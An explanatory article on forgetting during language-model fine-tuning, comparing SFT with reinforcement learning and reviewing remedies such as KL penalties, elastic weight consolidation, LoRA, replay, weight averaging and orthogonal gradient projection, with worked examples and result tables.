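In the two-parameter example, the old skill is gone, because the old value of a can't be recovered from the final values of a and b. Only old data could restore it. In a language model, a lower score can also mean that an ability remains but the usual prompt no longer brings it out.

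Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2024. A prompt rarely specifies a task completely, so the model has to infer which task the user wants, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. The chance of a right answer is then

P(right) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(right | prompt, task)

Suppose a model treats a prompt as a translation request 95% of the time and translates correctly in 80% of those cases. Its overall accuracy is then 76%, ignoring correct answers it gives while doing another task. After fine-tuning on summaries, it treats the same prompt as a translation request only 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy falls to 16%, although it translates as well as before.

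*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of drop spurious forgetting. In controlled experiments with invented data, the researchers found that the first training steps on a new task can disrupt task alignment, their term for the link between a request and the stored knowledge needed to answer it. Freezing the model's bottom layers substantially improved results in four settings where a model learns one thing after another. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the disruption mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, fine-tuning only the output layers should reverse it.

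Rewording the prompt is the simplest way to test whether an ability has survived. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that Kotha's group restored lost abilities with a different prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt can also restore them, and this brought InstructGPT's score on one reading test most of the way back to GPT-3's. Zheng's group briefly retrained a model on a few old examples, which undid much of the apparent loss.

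Retraining a model to test whether it kept an ability requires a control, because the retraining could teach the ability again. With facts, a researcher can retrain on some and test on others. Learning one person's birthplace doesn't teach the model an unrelated person's, so if accuracy on the other facts recovers, the model must have kept them. With a general skill such as translation, a fair test compares the model with a similar one that never had the skill, giving both the same few examples. Failure to recover an ability is weaker evidence than success, because a better prompt might have worked.

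A wrong guess about the task doesn't explain the factual losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured, because their training and test questions had the same format and a model trained only on known facts hardly forgot anything. But the lost facts may not be fully erased. In their account, Milan's link with Italy can survive while a stronger link with Greece outranks it, so some forgotten facts may be neither fully erased nor merely hidden. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, it was still unclear in October 2026 what hides an ability and whether more training on the new data alone could reveal it again.

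### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. The reinforcement learning used a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and a programming test. Because more training usually means more forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

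As the model learned the new task, its scores on the old tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT, even at the same level of new-task performance. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task from SFT came with sharp losses on the old tests. A robot-control model learning to pick up a can showed a similar difference. Using a larger model didn't help in the chemistry experiment, where SFT produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

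To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two other methods on the chemistry task. One sampled answers from the model and trained it only on the correct ones, which caused about as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. The other trained it on fixed answers from outside the model, both right and wrong, and caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So the reduced forgetting came from training on the model's own answers, not from learning which answers to avoid.

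Many different outputs can solve the same task, and some are much closer than others to what the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that is given an image of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network initially gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The table shows two ways it could reach 99% accuracy.

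| Invented network | Digit 0 | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0 |
| Spreads its answers | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| Nearly always says 0 | 98% | 0.25% | 0.2% | 3.0 |

Reinforcement learning tends towards the result in the second row, because it reweights answers the network already gives. SFT's result depends on its example answers. If they label every even digit "0", SFT produces the result in the third row, which is equally accurate but about 20 times as far from the starting point.

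Shenfeld and colleagues propose that this distance predicts forgetting:

predicted by: average over new-task prompts of KL(starting model ‖ trained model)

The KL divergence can be computed without any old data. The researchers tested it as a measure of forgetting on the small network, which had also learned to recognise clothing. They trained the network further on digits and checked how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while several measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

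They also tested the explanation by changing the SFT data. In the small network, SFT on correct labels calculated to require the least KL change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. These experiments provide stronger evidence than the correlation because they vary the KL change while keeping SFT as the method. The results also fit earlier findings that FLAME improved factual accuracy by using the model's own answers for SFT and that rewriting safety data in the target model's style preserved more of its reasoning.

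The proof behind the idea is more limited. When the reward is either 0 or 1, keeping only a model's correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to its current one. Repeating this step leads to the correct solution closest to the starting model, but only if the set of possible models has a simple geometric shape, which is generally not the case for neural networks.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused smaller KL changes and less forgetting than SFT. But the correlation between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, a larger KL change came with less forgetting. The estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. KL still looks like a useful warning sign of forgetting, though not the law that Shenfeld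 and colleagues call it.

The 2026 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues support the claim indirectly. Self-distillation, which penalises KL in the same direction as the formula above, preserved known facts much better than methods that limited parameter changes. The test covered one kind of knowledge in a small model, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is unknown for the largest models.

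Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old abilities. InstructGPT's reading comprehension scores fell sharply after RLHF, despite a KL penalty. Training a model to give correct answers can change it very little, but rewarding a preferred style may require large changes to almost every answer.

### Limiting changes to outputs or parameters

The KL penalty in RLHF needs no old data, but the developer has to run a reference model alongside the one being trained. A strong penalty also reduces how much that model learns. The reference is usually the model after SFT, so the penalty can't restore anything that SFT has already damaged. This may be one reason a much stronger penalty failed to bring back InstructGPT's reading scores.

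Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to parameters according to their importance for old tasks:

new loss + (λ/2) × sum over parameters i of F_i × (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here θ_i is the current value of a parameter, θ_i,old is its value before the new training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures the parameter's importance as the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that parameter, computed on old examples. In the two-parameter example, the old skill depends only on a, so F is zero for b. Training then leaves a at 1.1 and raises b to 1.9, so the model learns the new skill without harming the old one.

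The method works so well there because one parameter is irrelevant to the old skill. In a language model, knowledge is spread across many parameters, but the penalty treats each one separately. In the Kaplan experiment, the method protected known facts somewhat better than ordinary SFT but much less well than self-distillation. It also requires storing a copy of every parameter and an importance value for each, which adds 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Computing the importance values requires old data, and most users of an open model don't have its pre-training data.

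Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix:

W = W_old + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training changes only 131,072 numbers, which saves a lot of memory. Dan Biderman and colleagues summed up LoRA's expected effect in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

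In safety experiments by Sun and colleagues, LoRA didn't always reduce forgetting. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% on following precise instructions with LoRA and 41.2% with ordinary training. But after SFT and then DPO, it scored 16.8% with LoRA and 43.3% with ordinary training. Its score on graduate-level science questions also fell to 10.3% with LoRA, compared with 26.9% with ordinary training. LoRA's low rank limits each weight update to a few directions but doesn't limit its size, so the update can still have a large effect on every answer.

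### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so the training loss rises when an old ability gets worse. In the two-parameter example, adding the old loss to the new one leads training to a = 1 and b = 2, where both losses are zero. PPO-ptx, which recovered much of the ability InstructGPT had lost, replays pre-training text.

Replay works only for abilities that the replayed data covers. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different group from the developers of FLAME, tested it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pre-training data is public. They replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data, which came to 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pre-training set. Replay beat a simple average of the weights only on reading comprehension, and did worse on common sense and translation.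 They suggest that such a small sample may underrepresent some abilities.

Replay also requires more computation. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, adding 10,000 general instruction examples to safety SFT raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes and input tokens from 4 million to 25 million.

### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

Model averaging combines the parameters from before and after RLHF:

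θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

When α is 0.2, each parameter moves only a fifth of the way from its old value to its new one. Developers do this calculation after training, so they can try many values of α without training again.

Lin and colleagues compared this with other remedies for the alignment tax. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then aligned it with preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, mainly through rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the language model trained on those answers. To measure the tax, they compared the model before and after alignment on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, so their measure leaves out any loss from the initial SFT.

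As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters or output probabilities, using LoRA, and averaging the weights repeatedly during training. All of these reduced the loss of ability, but they also reduced the reward. Simply averaging the weights of the models from before and after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these methods. It also did much better than a KL penalty in experiments with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT.

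They recommend an α of 0.2, which consistently reduced the tax in their tests without reducing alignment performance. This is surprising because the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the parameter change from RLHF. It suggests that much of that change was unnecessary for the higher reward.

Their explanation starts from the idea that each model relies on many weak clues, which they call features. Two models trained differently may use partly different features, and an average of the two can use both sets. In their simplified theory, each feature fails with probability p, each model uses n features, and the two models share m of them. If both models' features help with the same task, the accuracies are

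one model: F((1 − p) × √n)

averaged model: F((1 − p) × √n × √(2n/(n + m)))

where F is an increasing function. With 20 features each and 10 in common, averaging raises the number inside F by 15%. With no features in common it rises by 41%, and with all 20 in common it doesn't rise at all. If the two tasks have nothing in common, averaging brings no benefit, because the features one model uses say nothing about the other model's task.

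A model's lower layers perform general functions, such as representing words, that are useful for both alignment and translation. The theory therefore predicts that averaging the lower layers will help most. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing the 26 layers into three parts and averaging one part at a time. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. This experiment is better evidence than the formulas because the theory describes a one-layer classifier.

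They then developed heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of the model's three parts its own α while keeping the mean of the three values fixed. They choose the values to make the averaged model likely to produce about 2,000 high-reward answers generated by the aligned model, so the method needs no data from the old tasks. It gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than uniform averaging with all three alignment methods they tried. Dividing the layers into six or nine parts worked slightly worse than three, probably because the extra freedom let the method favour reward over old abilities.

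The two-parameter example shows how averaging each parameter by a different amount can help. Averaging the starting and final values equally gives a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, with an old loss of 0.36 and a new loss of 1. Keeping the old a and taking the new b gives a = 1.1 and b = 0.9. The mean α is still a half and the new loss is still 1, but the old loss falls to 0.01.

Lin and colleagues also applied the method to two public Zephyr models, with α set to 0.2. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, as the judge, rated a model's answer above GPT-4's answer.

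| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| with averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| with averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose slightly. These figures don't include the models' scores before preference training, so they don't show how much of the alignment tax was removed by averaging. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging didn't remove all of it.

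Averaging did more harm in the safety experiments by Sun and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for resisting harmful requests rose from 45 to 90 after SFT, but uniform averaging brought it back down to 67. That drop may be too large for a model that has to refuse reliably. Sun and colleagues didn't test the version that averages different layers by different amounts.

### Removing the conflicting part of each step

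Orthogonal gradient projection, the method that Sun and colleagues proposed in February 2026, changes each training step before it can do damage. It uses a small set of examples for each ability the developer wants to protect and computes the gradient of the loss on each set. The method turns these gradients into directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, u₁, u₂ and so on. It then removes the part of the safety gradient g that lies along them:

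g_projected = g − sum over j of ⟨g, u_j⟩ × u_j

At the start of the two-parameter example, the old gradient is (0.2, 0), so the protected direction is (1, 0). The new gradient is (−4, −4). Its inner product with the protected direction is −4, and removing the component along that direction leaves (0, −4). The step now changes only b, from −0.1 to 0.3. The new loss falls to 2.56, compared with 1.44 for an ordinary step, but the old loss stays at 0.01. Further steps keep a at 1.1 and bring b to 1.9, where the new loss is zero.

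The projection also blocks helpful changes, so a never moves from 1.1 to its ideal value of 1. If a had started at exactly 1, the old gradient would have been zero and the method would have had no direction to protect on the first step. The method guarantees only that a very small step won't change the losses on the chosen examples, and it has to recompute the directions as the parameters move.

Sun and colleagues used one set of examples to protect helpfulness and another to protect truthfulness. They tested the method on safety training with SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO. The table gives the results for SFT followed by DPO, using the StrongREJECT score to measure safety.

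| Training | Qwen 7B, safety | Qwen 7B, SimpleQA | Qwen 7B, MMLU | Qwen 7B, IFEval | Llama 8B, safety | Llama 8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 43.3 |
| Averaging | 73.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 16.8 |
| Replay of general data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 | 75.7 | 59.2 |
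| Projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 57.7 |

For Qwen, projection kept the safety gain and nearly all of the instruction-following score, although its MMLU score fell further than with ordinary training. Llama still lost almost 10 points on instruction-following with projection. Averaging preserved more instruction-following ability but less of the safety gain.

The paper's headline figure makes the method look better than these results do. The figure is the average percentage change from the starting model across ten tests, and for Llama the projection raises it from 19.7% to 33.0%. SimpleQA alone adds 15.8 points to this average. The model's SimpleQA accuracy is 0.28% without the projection and 3.28% with it, a small difference that becomes a large percentage change because the model started at only 1.90%. The other nine tests together got slightly worse. The model could also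 have gained the SimpleQA points by guessing more often.

The method directly protects only the abilities covered by the chosen examples. Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy was 1.9% when Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness during DPO and 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness, but protecting only truthfulness made the model worse at following instructions. The method also failed to preserve SimpleQA accuracy when they computed the directions only once. With updates, 100 to 200 examples for each direction were enough. Safety SFT then took 2 hours 56 minutes, about 60% longer than ordinary SFT but shorter than replay.

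### What each method requires

All of these methods need access to the model's weights, so customers who can use a commercial model only through its interface normally can't apply them. The methods differ in what else they require and in the size of the models researchers have tried them on. The last column covers only the experiments described above.

| Method | Old data needed | Main extra cost | Largest model tested |
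|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | Running the reference model during training | 175 billion parameters |
| Replay | Examples of every ability to protect | More training tokens | 175 billion |
| Elastic weight consolidation | A sample for measuring importance | Two extra numbers per parameter | 1.5 billion |
| LoRA | None | None, and it saves memory | 8 billion |
| Model averaging | None | Keeping the weights from before alignment | 8 billion |
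| Orthogonal projection | 100 to 200 examples per direction | Extra gradients, and a stored direction as large as the model for each ability | 8 billion |

Only the KL penalty and replay have been tested at a scale close to that of a commercial product, in OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. OpenAI tested the penalty with and without replay, and the penalty alone didn't prevent large losses in reading and translation.

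A company with its own pre-training text can replay examples chosen to match the abilities it wants to keep. Someone working with an open model usually lacks that text, but can average the model's weights with those from before preference training if the developer has published both, as Zephyr's developers did. For safety training, the two-model comparison above supports using projection rather than averaging when reliable refusals matter most, if the developer can collect examples of the abilities at risk.
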